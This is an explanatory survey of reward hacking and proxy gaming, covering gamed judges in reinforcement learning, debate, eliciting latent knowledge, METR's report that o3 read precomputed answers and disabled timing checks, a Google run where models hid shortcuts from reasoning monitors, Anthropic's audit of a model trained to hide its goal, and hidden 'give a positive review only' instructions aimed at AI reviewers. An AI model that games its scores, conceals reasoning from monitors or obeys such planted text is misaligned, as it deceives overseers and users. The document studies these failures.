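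Giving a judge more to check can also increase gaming. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions about images and added a reward for citing visual evidence. On safety questions, a program checked the evidence by looking for keywords. With this check, the smallest model's gaming rate rose from 25.5% to 27.7%, and larger models also gamed the reward more. On chart questions, an AI judge checked whether the evidence matched the image, and gaming fell from 10.0% to 8.5%.

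Yao and colleagues conclude that extra information helps only if the check is reliable. This is plausible, since a model can mention the right objects without looking at the picture. But the two checks were on different tasks, which may explain some of the contrast. The AI judge for the charts was also the reference model in the safety experiments, and a model trained to score well with it might get higher scores from it than from other judges.

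### Errors that the judge's verdicts can't reveal

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that developers can't, in general, detect gaming from the training data alone. Let p be the share of answers that a judge accepts and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the judge never rejects a correct answer, the share of all answers that are correct is p(1 − q). Suppose training raises p from 80% to 90% and q from 25% to 40%. The reward goes up, but the share of correct answers falls from 60% to 54%.

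Two worlds could have the same judge and the same policy, but in one every answer the judge accepts is correct, and in the other some are wrong. Training depends only on the judge's verdicts, so it would proceed identically in both worlds, with the same questions, answers, verdicts and internal states of the policy. Analyzing these therefore can't show which world we are in, and neither can collecting more verdicts from the same judge.

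The proof assumes that nobody has any information about what is correct beyond the original judge's verdicts. But a person who can add knows that 5 + 8 + 28 isn't 31, whatever the judge decided. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a stronger judge, but it means that any guarantee has to come from information outside those verdicts.

Indirect signs may still be useful. Mahmoud and colleagues took answers the policy wrote when it could see the rubric and tracked how likely it was to write them without seeing the rubric. This measure rose and fell with the panel's scores (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and indicated roughly when to stop training. It needs no outside judge, but that also means there is no guarantee it would work elsewhere.

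Moya and colleagues also tested auditing as a remedy. A small language model had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, but the judge checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and the right last two digits, so the model could pass by copying it. After training, the judge accepted 99.4% of the answers, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers then audited a random quarter of the accepted answers and adjusted training to make the errors they found less likely. Accuracy rose to 95.2%, almost as high as the 97.2% they got by auditing every accepted answer.

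This is encouraging for developers who can run some reliable checks but not many. The task was very favorable, though. The model had one simple way to cheat, which the researchers had taught it beforehand, so a small sample was certain to include it. The audits were also always right. Auditing the health adviser might require a blood test or a second consultation, and a small sample could miss rare errors.

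### Changing the score during training

Correcting the judge between rounds of training helps with extremal Goodhart, and the 2022 formula gives a rough idea of how much. Suppose developers divide a reinforcement learning run of total distance d into k equal parts and train a new judge before each part. Each part then adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) to the gold score, for a total of

d(α − β log d + β log k).

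The new judges add βd log k. Ten rounds add about 2.3βd and a hundred rounds only twice that, so the returns diminish. The calculation also assumes that every new judge is as good on the policy's new answers as the first judge was on the old ones.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) corrected the reward much more often. They trained one model for mental health counseling, using a reward model that had learned from psychologists' preferences, and a second model for creative writing. Every five steps, a more capable AI model read 32 recent answers with their scores and could describe one new bad habit that the reward model seemed to score highly. A judge then checked every answer for these habits, and each one it found reduced the reward by 0.5.

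Without the penalties, about 60% of the counseling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". The counseling model's score on a separate test peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. With the penalties, it peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80. In creative writing, the penalties raised the peak from 58.9 to 62.1 and the final score from 54.8 to 60.5. They delayed and reduced the decline but did not prevent it, since both models still ended slightly below their peaks.

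Baldo and colleagues also retrained the counseling reward model on the bad habits they had found. A policy trained on the new version alone also gamed it. The penalties probably worked better because they responded to each habit as it spread, but they depend on the more capable model detecting the habit. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns that a judge and a policy that adapt to each other may settle on gaming that is harder to detect.

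### Debate with a weaker judge

The best evidence for the optimistic side comes from debate, in which a second AI model criticizes an answer before the judge decides. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on competition mathematics with a smaller Gemini model as the judge. The same model learned to play both solver and critic, while the judge stayed fixed during training and didn't see the correct answers. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the fraction of votes that accepted the solution, and the critic's was the fraction that rejected it.

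Without a critic, the solver soon learned to game the judge by writing comments that impersonated the judge or the absent critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training. Its accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, and the judge remained about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones. Training on the answer key reached 77.3%, so debate with the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the answer key.

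The gain in peak accuracy is small, but the stability matters more, because developers without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training. Some of the stability may come from gentler training, since Kenton and colleagues used a quarter of the learning rate for debate and trained the solver on only half of each batch. Gentler training less convincingly explains the higher peak and the judge's steady accuracy.

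Debate could also help a judge keep up with an improving policy, because the critic improves too and gives the judge more help. When the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning, the solver gamed it faster, but letting the solver reply to the critic made up for much of the difference. Fixed critics did no better than having no critic, so the critic had to learn alongside the solver.

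The critic can also game the judge. Without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favored length. Kenton and colleagues think this usually happens unless developers restrict the players, and they limited criticisms to 150 words. Against the weakened judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution. In a separate test, the researchers rewarded the critic for convincing the judge of the truth, whether the solution was right or wrong, and it improved only slowly.

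The experiment also used mathematics, where a judge can check a criticism by following the steps. A critic could similarly point out that the health adviser had buried its advice to see a doctor, and the judge could confirm this by reading the answer. But if the adviser and the critic disagreed about what a blood test would show, the judge could rely only on their arguments.

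## Can an AI know the truth and still be rewarded for something else?

When the health adviser and its critic disagree about what a blood test would show, one of them may well be right. A capable model that has read a user's symptoms could estimate the result better than its judge can. An optimist might argue that this is enough to make the goal measurable, because a system that models a fact accurately has, in a sense, already measured it.

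But training raises the judge's score without using the adviser's own estimate. Suppose the adviser internally estimates a 70% chance of heart disease, and the judge gives 0.6 to an answer that sends the user to a hospital and 0.9 to a well-written answer about muscle strain. Training will then favor the answer about muscle strain. The adviser's knowledge about the user affects its reward only if it helps the adviser write answers that the judge scores highly.

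*Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (Dragan, 2024), a talk by the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind, describes how the worry about misaligned AI has changed. Around 2015, Dragan feared that a robot told to clean a room would knock down a house of cards because it wouldn't realize that anyone cared about it. Language models now know this sort of thing, and Dragan's current worry is that developers can't extract that knowledge and make it the target of training. Asking the model is promising but unreliable. When one model had to explain its answer, it rejected making people merely think they were happy, but it accepted this when it could answer only yes or no.

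### The vault and the two reporters

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, describes a thought experiment that isolates this problem. An AI guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes the camera's video so far and a possible plan of action, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out a plan whose video they should like. Many plans are too complicated for people to follow, so they can judge them only by the video.

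One plan might stop a thief, while another might let the thief take the diamond but tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond. The two videos look the same, so they get the same rating. More cameras would help, but a very capable AI might fool them all, and ARC considers it dangerous to rely on extra sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI.

The predictor's calculations must represent the tampering somewhere, because otherwise it couldn't predict what a tampered camera will show. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a second output that uses those calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" Developers train the reporter on simple cases where people are sure of the answer, and hope that its answers stay truthful in cases that people can't follow.

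Training could produce at least two kinds of reporter. A direct translator puts what the predictor represents into human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator checks whether the diamond's location is inside the vault. A human simulator instead works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer.

Suppose people label all 10,000 training questions correctly. Both reporters get a perfect score, so training favors neither. If people get 20 labels wrong, the translator is marked wrong on those 20 questions, while the simulator keeps its perfect score because it makes the same mistakes people do. The reporters disagree only when the tampering is good enough to fool people. The simulator then reports that the diamond is safe, and the AI still has an incentive to choose the plan that tampers with the camera.

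A reporter for the health adviser could fail in the same way. If auditors see only the written record, a simulator asked whether the user mentioned chest pain will answer according to the record. The question has a definite answer and the developers' system contains it, but they can't be sure of getting it out.

### Would better training data help?

Christiano and colleagues try several methods of collecting data that would tell the two reporters apart, and for each method they look for a case in which it fails.

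A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool the other people watching, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that people could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while the observers consider only 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that imitates the observers gets this case wrong. But a reporter that checks all 100 weaknesses, as a perfectly thorough person would, gets every training case right and still won't report an attack that relies on physics nobody understands.

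AI assistants could teach people the physics. This may take far more computing power than training the vault's AI did, just as it may be harder to explain why a protein folds as it does than to train a network that predicts its shape. Developers could also search directly for the model of the world that makes the best predictions and have people reason with it. But that model might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond or a thief.

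ARC later offered prizes for other ideas. One was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, because a translator distinguishes between situations that look identical on camera. ARC's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which a reporter could vary its answers without being any more honest, by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick any situation that fits the video.

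These counterexamples show that training could produce a dishonest reporter, but not that it usually would. ARC wants a method that works in the worst case, so it rejects a proposal over a single plausible failure. Christiano and colleagues themselves found it plausible that direct translation would be the most natural way for a reporter to answer. An optimist could accept every counterexample and still expect training to produce a direct translator, but a good training score would not confirm that it had.

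### The dispute over Barnett's argument

A related dispute is about values rather than facts. For years, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, had warned that human values are complex and that leaving out any part of them could be disastrous. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) argues that language models should make these researchers more optimistic.

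Barnett separates three things an AI might do: understand what people value, tell developers in a usable form how good an outcome is, and care about good outcomes. He agrees that MIRI always expected AI to manage the first and considered the third hard. But he argues that MIRI also expected the second to be hard, and that GPT-4 could do it nearly as well as an average person. In his view, developers would soon be able to ask a model whether an outcome was good and use its answers as a value function.

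Yudkowsky replied that at no point since 1996 had he thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of. He argued that the complexity of human values matters because all of it has to get into the AI's preferences, and that getting it into the AI's predictions isn't enough. He compared better predictions to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which would be useful but wouldn't solve the main problem. Barnett answered that this misrepresented him, because he had explicitly written in his post that MIRI never expected AI to fail to understand human values.

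Barnett accepted another commenter's summary that human values are too complex to get into an AI by chance, but that a very short instruction, "ask GPT what is good", now points to them. An opponent objected that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is also a short instruction, and that nobody thinks it solves alignment. Others considered this a bad comparison because a person on the phone would be slower than the AI and lack most of the context, whereas a language model could be part of the AI and share all its information.

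Barnett seems right on this narrower point. Marklund and colleagues' bound concerns how much information about people's preferences a score has to contain, and a score can get a great deal of it simply by pointing to a trained model. But the model's answers would still have to stay reliable when a policy is trained to score well on them, and small policies have already learned to fool capable judges by inventing rules and refusing requests. Barnett's standard is the judgment of an ordinary person, and ordinary people also rated the videos of the vault.

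A value function also needs an accurate description of what it is valuing. GPT-4 could easily rate losing the diamond as bad, but to score a plan correctly it would need information about whether the plan loses the diamond. Barnett's proposal therefore depends on something like ARC's honest reporter.

The remaining disagreement is about whether training can give an AI good values. One of MIRI's defenders argued that reality "bites back" against false beliefs, because an AI that reasons badly will fail at many tasks, but not against wrong values. A critic replied that developers choose what to penalize in training, so if half the examples reward good conduct, an AI with bad values will lose as many points as one with false beliefs. The defender answered that an AI with some other goal might behave well in training because it expects this to serve that goal, and it would then lose no points.

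The critic is right that training can shape conduct as strongly as it shapes beliefs. But the defender's last point raises the same problem as the two reporters, since two sets of goals can produce the same behavior wherever anyone checks. Another commenter added that a better understanding of the world makes every goal easier to specify, including the wrong ones. The outcome therefore depends on how easily training finds the intended goal compared with the alternatives, and GPT-4's good answers provide little evidence about that.

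### Models that recognize their own cheating

Language models already tamper with measurements. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how OpenAI's o3 cheated on tests of programming and AI research. One task asked it to write a very fast program for a graphics chip. o3's program searched the computer's memory for the correct answer, which the scoring system had already worked out, and returned that instead of doing the calculation. The program also disabled the step that allowed the scorer to time it properly, so it appeared to run almost infinitely fast.

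METR then asked o3 ten times whether its plan matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks it reliably thought its shortcuts were acceptable, so it did not always recognize that it was cheating. METR also added instructions to one task and ran each version 20 times. Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs, although it may have recognized the scenario as artificial.

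METR found cheating in 0.7% of o3's runs on one large set of tasks and in about 30% of its runs on a second set, where the model could usually see exactly how the scorer worked. The second set may also have been harder, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the scorer.

These results show that knowing what people want isn't enough to make a model do it. They are weaker evidence that asking a model reveals what it knows. METR could see the cheating in the code, so a model that reported what it knew and a model that predicted METR's opinion would both have answered "no". To tell the two apart, someone would have to ask about a cheat they couldn't recognize themselves.

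The problem may now be less common. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. METR warned in 2025 that if obvious cheating disappeared, people would need to check more carefully. The decline could mean that developers fixed the problem, or that they penalized the cheating they detected and taught models to hide the rest.

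A finding from Google shows how a model can start to hide its shortcuts. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to look for cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to this reasoning too. The run was small and not part of any released model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the results. Words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

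If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, every 100 at the start would have become 126 by the end. Silent shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46 and openly discussed ones would have fallen from about 89 to 80, so someone who looked only for the latter would have seen an improvement. The penalty probably caused the silence, because in a comparable run where it could not reach the reasoning, the model kept discussing shortcuts about as often as before. Google cites this as a reason not to penalize what models write in their reasoning.

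### Auditing a model that wanted high scores

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Anthropic, March 2025) describes a more extreme case, which researchers created deliberately. They invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They taught Claude 3.5 Haiku about all 52 using invented documents, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five, although nothing connected them to the 47 except its belief that reward models gave them high scores. It had learned the general goal of doing whatever would score well. The researchers also trained it never to admit this goal.

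Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the hidden goal. The fourth was the only team without access to the training data, which contained the invented documents. A researcher on the fastest team found the documents in 90 minutes using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features people can often interpret. But a simple search of the training data for texts about AI misbehavior worked equally well, so this success didn't show that the tool had extracted hidden knowledge.

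A follow-up test did better at explaining why the model put chocolate in an omelette recipe. Searching the training data for similar recipes revealed nothing suspicious, but the sparse autoencoder showed that features related to reward-model errors were active while the model wrote. Turning those features on and off changed whether it added the chocolate. This is some evidence that developers can find a model's reason for doing something even when the model refuses to give it.

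The audit was easier than a real one would be, because a small set of documents explained everything. Ordinary training also may not produce such a goal. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI published a test that teaches a model what its grader and another authority, such as the user or the law, each favor, then tracks which one the model tries to satisfy as training proceeds. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find a shift toward the grader. Training on scores therefore doesn't always make a model pursue the scores themselves.

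### Reading the model's internal states

If developers can read what a model represents, they could try to base the reward on that reading. The adviser would lose points when its internal activity indicated heart disease but its answer didn't. The reading would then become another proxy, and training could change the internal activity so that the tool no longer detected the problem, much as the penalty in Google's run changed the written reasoning.

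METR suggests a less direct use, in which developers repair the scoring code when a monitor detects cheating but don't punish the model. Training is then less likely to teach the model to avoid the monitor. The repaired score reflects some of the model's knowledge, but only about faults that developers can both detect and repair.

ARC hopes to produce readings that remain accurate even when developers train against them. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by an ARC researcher, describes the plan. ARC would watch a network during training, record the structure that forms, and use it to calculate how often the network would do something catastrophic. Developers would then train the network to lower that number. The calculation must never assume that unexamined behavior resembles examined behavior.

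The same researcher illustrates the rule by asking whether more of the whole numbers below 2³⁰ have an even or an odd number of prime factors. If someone checks 100 of them and finds 60 even and 40 odd, ordinary sampling puts the difference at 20/100, or 20% of all the numbers. ARC's kind of estimate starts from an argument that the two should be about equally common and adjusts only for the numbers that were checked, which gives 20/2³⁰, or about 0.000002%. By the same rule, an AI system's good behavior in 100 tests is no reason to expect good behavior in the next one, and any such expectation has to come from understanding how the network works.

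For simple networks with random weights, ARC has a method that beats sampling. Trained networks are harder, and the researcher writes that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single substantial example of finding and using the structure in a trained network. Another part of the plan would detect when an answer looks good for the wrong reasons, which would deal with the tampered camera directly. In 2021 ARC hoped that by the end of 2022 it would either make significant progress on eliciting knowledge or understand clearly why it was hard. By 2026 work on detecting such answers was mostly on hold, because nobody had managed to state the problem as a precise mathematical conjecture.

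Researchers can check a method of this kind only with cases where they know the truth but the people or judges who supplied the training labels were fooled. Anthropic's experiment is a start, since its researchers planted the goal themselves. A harder test would hide the goal without leaving documents about it, and then keep training against the tool to see whether the tool's readings stayed correct.

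### Rewarding confessions

A developer could also ask the model to report its faults after each answer, and the developer could reward that report separately. OpenAI has tried this, scoring the report only for honesty and leaving the reward for the original answer unchanged. If the report affected that reward, a model that cheated would lose points by admitting it.

Whether a model that has cheated scores higher by confessing depends on the judge. Suppose the model's report scores 1 point if the judge believes it and 0 if not. Let d be the chance that the judge detects the cheating without help, and f the chance that it disbelieves a true confession. Denying the cheating scores 1 − d on average and confessing scores 1 − f, so confessing scores higher if the judge is more likely to detect the cheating than to disbelieve a confession (d > f).

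This condition should often hold for cheating like o3's. Finding a trick in a long program is hard, but almost anyone can confirm it once a confession identifies the line of code, so f is close to zero. Confessions therefore let a judge check more. They help less with a trick that the judge couldn't understand even after an explanation, because d would be close to zero and f might be large. A model trained this way might learn to confess only what the judge would believe, as the human simulator does.

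A convincing test would give models opportunities to cheat in ways that the researchers can detect but the training judge can't, and measure how often the models confess. A high confession rate for cheating that the judge can detect would not be enough evidence.

### Treating the score as evidence

All these methods are meant to improve the score. Another approach keeps the imperfect score but changes how the AI interprets it. Dragan describes a shift in the field from assuming designers can write down the correct reward to treating it as something the AI has to learn and be uncertain about.

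In inverse reward design, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and others proposed in 2017, the AI asks why its designers chose a particular score. The probability that they have goal g, given that they chose score r, is

P(g | r) ∝ P(g) · P(r | g).

Here P(r | g) is high if maximizing r in the situations the designers had in mind would have served g well. Suppose the health adviser's developers award a point for each relevant fact and have tested this score on answers of up to 300 words. They might care only about thoroughness, or they might also want answers that don't bury the important advice. The score serves both goals equally well in answers of this length, so if the two goals were equally likely before, they still are.

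Suppose the adviser could write 3,000 words, which would be 2 units better than a short answer under the first goal and 10 units worse under the second. An adviser that took the score literally would write the long answer. One that treated the score as evidence would expect a loss of 4 units, since 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 10 = −4, and would keep the answer short. Treating the score as evidence supplies some of what Armstrong's agent lacked, because the AI then distrusts the score most in situations that its designers hadn't considered. This works only if the AI's list of possible goals includes the right one, since an adviser that never considered that brevity might matter would see no risk in writing 3,000 words.

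Assistance games extend the idea to a continuing relationship. The person knows the goal, the AI doesn't, and both do well only if the AI serves it, so it is often worthwhile for the AI to ask. Suppose an AI adviser thinks there is a 70% chance that a patient wants an operation. Booking it would be worth 10 units if she does and would do 30 units of harm if she doesn't. Booking it without asking is therefore worth 7 − 9 = −2 on average. Asking first is worth 7 on average if she answers correctly, because the adviser books the operation only if she wants it.

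The AI also needs an accurate idea of how people's answers relate to their goals. A frightened patient may agree to an operation she doesn't want, and an adviser that always treats agreement as proof of what she wants will grow more confident in its mistake each time she agrees. In an example from Dragan, the person lacks information. A user asks an AI to book a table at a full restaurant, and the AI hacks the booking system and replaces another customer's name. The user sees only the reservation and gives a thumbs up.

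In theory, an AI in an assistance game would gain nothing by deceiving a person into giving it a thumbs up, because its objective is to achieve the person's goal, not to get approval. But developers would still have to train a system to behave this way, and if they scored its behavior by what people could see, they would again reward the AI that hacks the booking system.

Researchers can test for this on tasks where they know the real goal but the people giving feedback can't see everything. In one such study that Dragan mentions, which used ordinary human feedback, evaluators' ratings rose during training while actual performance fell, because the model's answers became harder to evaluate. An AI that treated feedback as evidence should do better on the same test, especially if it could influence the evaluators.

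ARC's researcher raises the same difficulty. Even if we could predict a network's behavior perfectly, we would still need to define good behavior. The researcher suggests an AI that helps users stay safe and learn about the world, and leaves hard questions for them to judge later. The AI would have to improve the world according to their later judgment, without manipulating that judgment. The researcher calls this a real technical problem and the most neglected part of ARC's work, and expects that ARC won't be able to test solutions for years.

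## What happens when the parties being rated study the rating model?

A model in training usually finds its judge's weaknesses by trial and error. People and companies can also study the model that rates them, test ideas on it and change their behavior before the next rating. Economists and computer scientists have analyzed this kind of adversarial Goodhart for years, and there are data on it from lending, company reports and phone use.

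Suppose the health adviser recommends clinics as well as treatments. A rating model scores each clinic on the follow-up care it reports, and clinics gain patients when their ratings rise.

### Announcing a rule

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt et al., 2015) describes a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury announces a rule for accepting or rejecting people. The Contestant sees the rule and can spend resources to change some features before the decision. The Jury wants to accept the people who deserved it based on their original features.

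If cheating costs everyone the same, the Jury can allow for it. Say a clinic needs 60 points to get onto the adviser's list, a place on the list is worth 10 units, and each faked point costs 1 unit. Clinics that deserve between 50 and 60 points will fake their way up to 60. If the adviser raises the cutoff to 70, only clinics that deserve at least 60 will find it worthwhile to reach 70. The list is then correct again, although a clinic that deserves 65 has to fake 5 points to get the place it deserves.

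More complicated costs make the Jury's problem much harder. Hardt and colleagues prove that finding a nearly optimal rule is then NP-hard, even if the Jury knows who deserves to be accepted, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, under a standard assumption, no fast method can always find even a rule that small changes can't improve. Both results concern the worst case, and a rater with a simple rule and a good idea of what cheating costs can do much better.

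### Unequal ability to inflate a score

Suppose a clinic gains b for each extra point it reports, and b rises with the weight the rating model gives the report. Inflating the report by m points costs the clinic m²/(2c), where c is the clinic's ability to game the rating. The clinic's profit from inflating, bm − m²/(2c), is largest when m = bc.

Clinic A deserves 5 points and has a c of 1. Clinic B deserves 4 points but has a c of 4, perhaps because it employs someone who understands the rating model.

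| Gain per point (b) | Clinic A reports | Clinic B reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 5.25 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 6 |

The worse clinic ranks higher once b exceeds 1/3. If both clinics had a c of 4, they would report 7 and 6 at b = 0.5, and the better clinic would still rank higher. So the ranking goes wrong because the clinics differ in their ability to game the rating, not because their scores are inflated.

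Frankel and Kartik (2022) analyze the general problem in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*. Data that people can manipulate become less informative the more decisions depend on them, so a decision-maker can do better by committing to use them less than seems justified. The abstract of their earlier paper "Muddled Information", quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The dark side of the internet, in a nutshell?* (2019), adds that when stakes are higher, the data reveal more about people's ability to game them and less about how people would naturally behave. Showing the data to more observers can therefore make the data less useful to those who already had access. For example, if two advisers use the same report and each gives clinics 0.25 per point, the clinics gain 0.5 per point in total and clinic B overtakes clinic A.

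### Does retraining settle down?

A rater that notices the gaming can retrain its model on the new data, and the clinics can then adapt again. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) study this loop for any prediction that changes what it predicts. They call a model stable if it is the most accurate one for the data that result from its use, so retraining on those data gives the same model.

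The clinic example shows why the loop may or may not get there. Let the clinics' true quality have a variance of 1 and their gaming ability a variance of C, and assume that the two are unrelated. The rating is b times the reported score, and each point of rating is worth 1 to a clinic, so reports contain an inflation of bc. The rater can subtract the average inflation, but the differences remain. If the rater later learns each clinic's true quality and fits a new weight to the latest reports, the weight becomes

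b_new = 1 / (1 + b²C).

A rater first trained on honest reports uses a weight of 1. With C = 1, repeated retraining changes the weight to 0.5, 0.8, 0.61 and 0.73, and it eventually settles at about 0.68. With C = 6.25, the weight eventually alternates between 0.8 and 0.2. At 0.8 the clinics game heavily, so retraining lowers the weight to 0.2, where they mostly stop gaming and retraining raises it back to 0.8. In this example, the weight settles only if C is below 4.

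The average squared error of the ratings is (1 − b)² + b⁴C. At C = 6.25 it is 2.6 when the weight is 0.8 and 0.65 when the weight is 0.2, or about 1.6 on average. A rater that ignored the reports and gave every clinic the same rating would have an error of 1, so in this case endless retraining is worse than having no measure.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

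ε < γ/β.

Here ε is how far the data move when the model changes, γ is how sharply the model's error rises away from its best setting, and β is how strongly changes in the data affect the direction in which training pushes the model. In plain terms, retraining works when people respond only weakly to the model. The survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) notes that this result doesn't depend on perfect prediction being possible. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) warns that retraining can diverge if any one of the theorem's assumptions fails. A stable model may still exist, but finding it can be computationally intractable. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the idea of stability to raters that choose at random from a mixture of models, which gives them another option when a single stable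 model is hard to find.

A stable model also need not be the best one. When C = 1, the error is lowest at a weight of 0.59, compared with the stable weight of 0.68. In Frankel and Kartik's model, too, the best policy is less sensitive to the data than the stable one, according to their slides for *Improving Information*. The gain in the clinic example is modest, with the error falling from 0.32 to 0.29. To keep it, the rater has to hold the weight at 0.59, even though 0.74 would be the most accurate weight for the reports that 0.59 produces. A rater that kept adjusting the weight to best fit the latest data would soon lose the gain.

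### Mortgages that looked safe

Subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with weak credit, are a well-documented case. American lenders sold about 30% of new subprime loans to investors in 1997 and almost 85% in 2006. Investors could see a borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the home. They couldn't see whether a loan officer had found out that the borrower might soon lose her job, so a lender that planned to sell the loan had little reason to check.

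In *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) found that credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained about 3% of the variation in interest rates in 1997 and almost 50% in 2006. This suggests that lenders increasingly ignored everything else. The economists then fitted a default model to loans from 1997 to 2000 and applied it to later loans. The model predicted that about 6% of the loans made in 2004 would default within two years, but 13.9% did. The table shows how far, in percentage points, such models underestimated defaults on the last two years' loans.

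| Default model | Loans from 2005 | Loans from 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted once, to loans from 1997–2000 | 14.7 | 25.5 |
| Refitted each year to all earlier loans | 8.3 | 15.1 |
| Refitted each year and told how house prices later changed | 4.9 | 6.1 |

Retraining helped, but the errors were still large. It would also have come too late, because nobody could know the two-year results of loans made in 2004 until 2006. Falling house prices explain much of the remaining error but not all of it, because defaults on loans from 2001 to 2004, when prices were still rising, were already well above the predictions. The errors were also larger for borrowers who had provided few documents, for whom a loan officer's inquiries would have mattered most. When the economists tested a similar model on loans with few documents from 1999 and 2000, before sales to investors grew rapidly, its average error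 was close to zero.

This did not require anyone to fake a credit score. Rajan and colleagues looked for borrowers whose scores dropped soon after they got a loan, which would suggest that they had inflated them. Such drops were more common among borrowers with high scores, but the default model did worst on borrowers with low ones. The scores stayed accurate, but a score of 620 no longer meant the same thing, because loan officers had previously checked borrowers in other ways too. According to the published version (2015), lenders had an incentive to make loans that rated well on the reported figures even when other information pointed to a worse borrower. A more precise credit score would not have removed that incentive.

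Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, tested default models on loans made between 2004 and 2016, including many made after the market for selling such loans to private investors had collapsed. Both the traditional and machine-learning models still did badly on loans from years other than those they were trained on. They attribute this to changes in the economy, which alter how a borrower's figures on the day of the loan relate to whether she later defaults. Training on a mix of good and bad years generally made the traditional model more stable but hardly helped the machine-learning one.

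This shows that a model's failure doesn't by itself prove that anyone adapted to it. It doesn't refute the earlier study, whose comparisons between kinds of borrower are hard to explain by the economy alone. But it does count against a simple version of the optimistic argument, because a more sophisticated model failed for the same reason as a simple one.

### Writing for machine readers

Companies adapt their wording, as well as their business, to the software that rates them. Many investors now use software to read companies' official filings and measure how negative they sound. In *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) used automated downloads and the holdings of investors equipped with AI to estimate how much of each company's audience was software. They found that companies with more software readers made their filings easier for machines to process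 and avoided language that algorithms would score as negative.

Cao and colleagues used two events to test whether the machines caused the change. In 2011 the finance researchers Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a study that gave investors and companies a list of negative words in financial documents. In 2018 the language model BERT became available. The results from both events support the view that companies were responding to the tools that read their filings. The effect was stronger among companies with more to gain. A less negative filing doesn't necessarily mislead anyone, but an investor who relied on the word list would have to work out whether the company had better news or had just avoided the listed words.

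In a cruder example, Nikkei Asia reported in July 2025 that it had found hidden instructions to AI reviewers in 17 research papers from 14 institutions. The papers contained phrases such as "give a positive review only" in white text or tiny type, which a person would overlook but a language model would read. One author defended this as a trap for reviewers who let AI do their work. Finding the instructions doesn't show that they changed any reviews.

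This trick takes almost no effort, but a journal can defeat it by giving the AI only the text a human reader would see. Visible persuasive writing is harder to guard against. Small models have already learned in training to write answers that impress a much more capable judge, and an author with access to the same judge could do something similar by testing hundreds of drafts on it.

### Measuring the cost of faking in Kenya

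A rater could also try to predict the gaming before it starts. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, tested this with a phone app in Kenya. The app recorded how people used their phones and paid them according to what it inferred, much as some lenders there use phone data to set credit limits. An earlier version, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), reports 1,557 participants.

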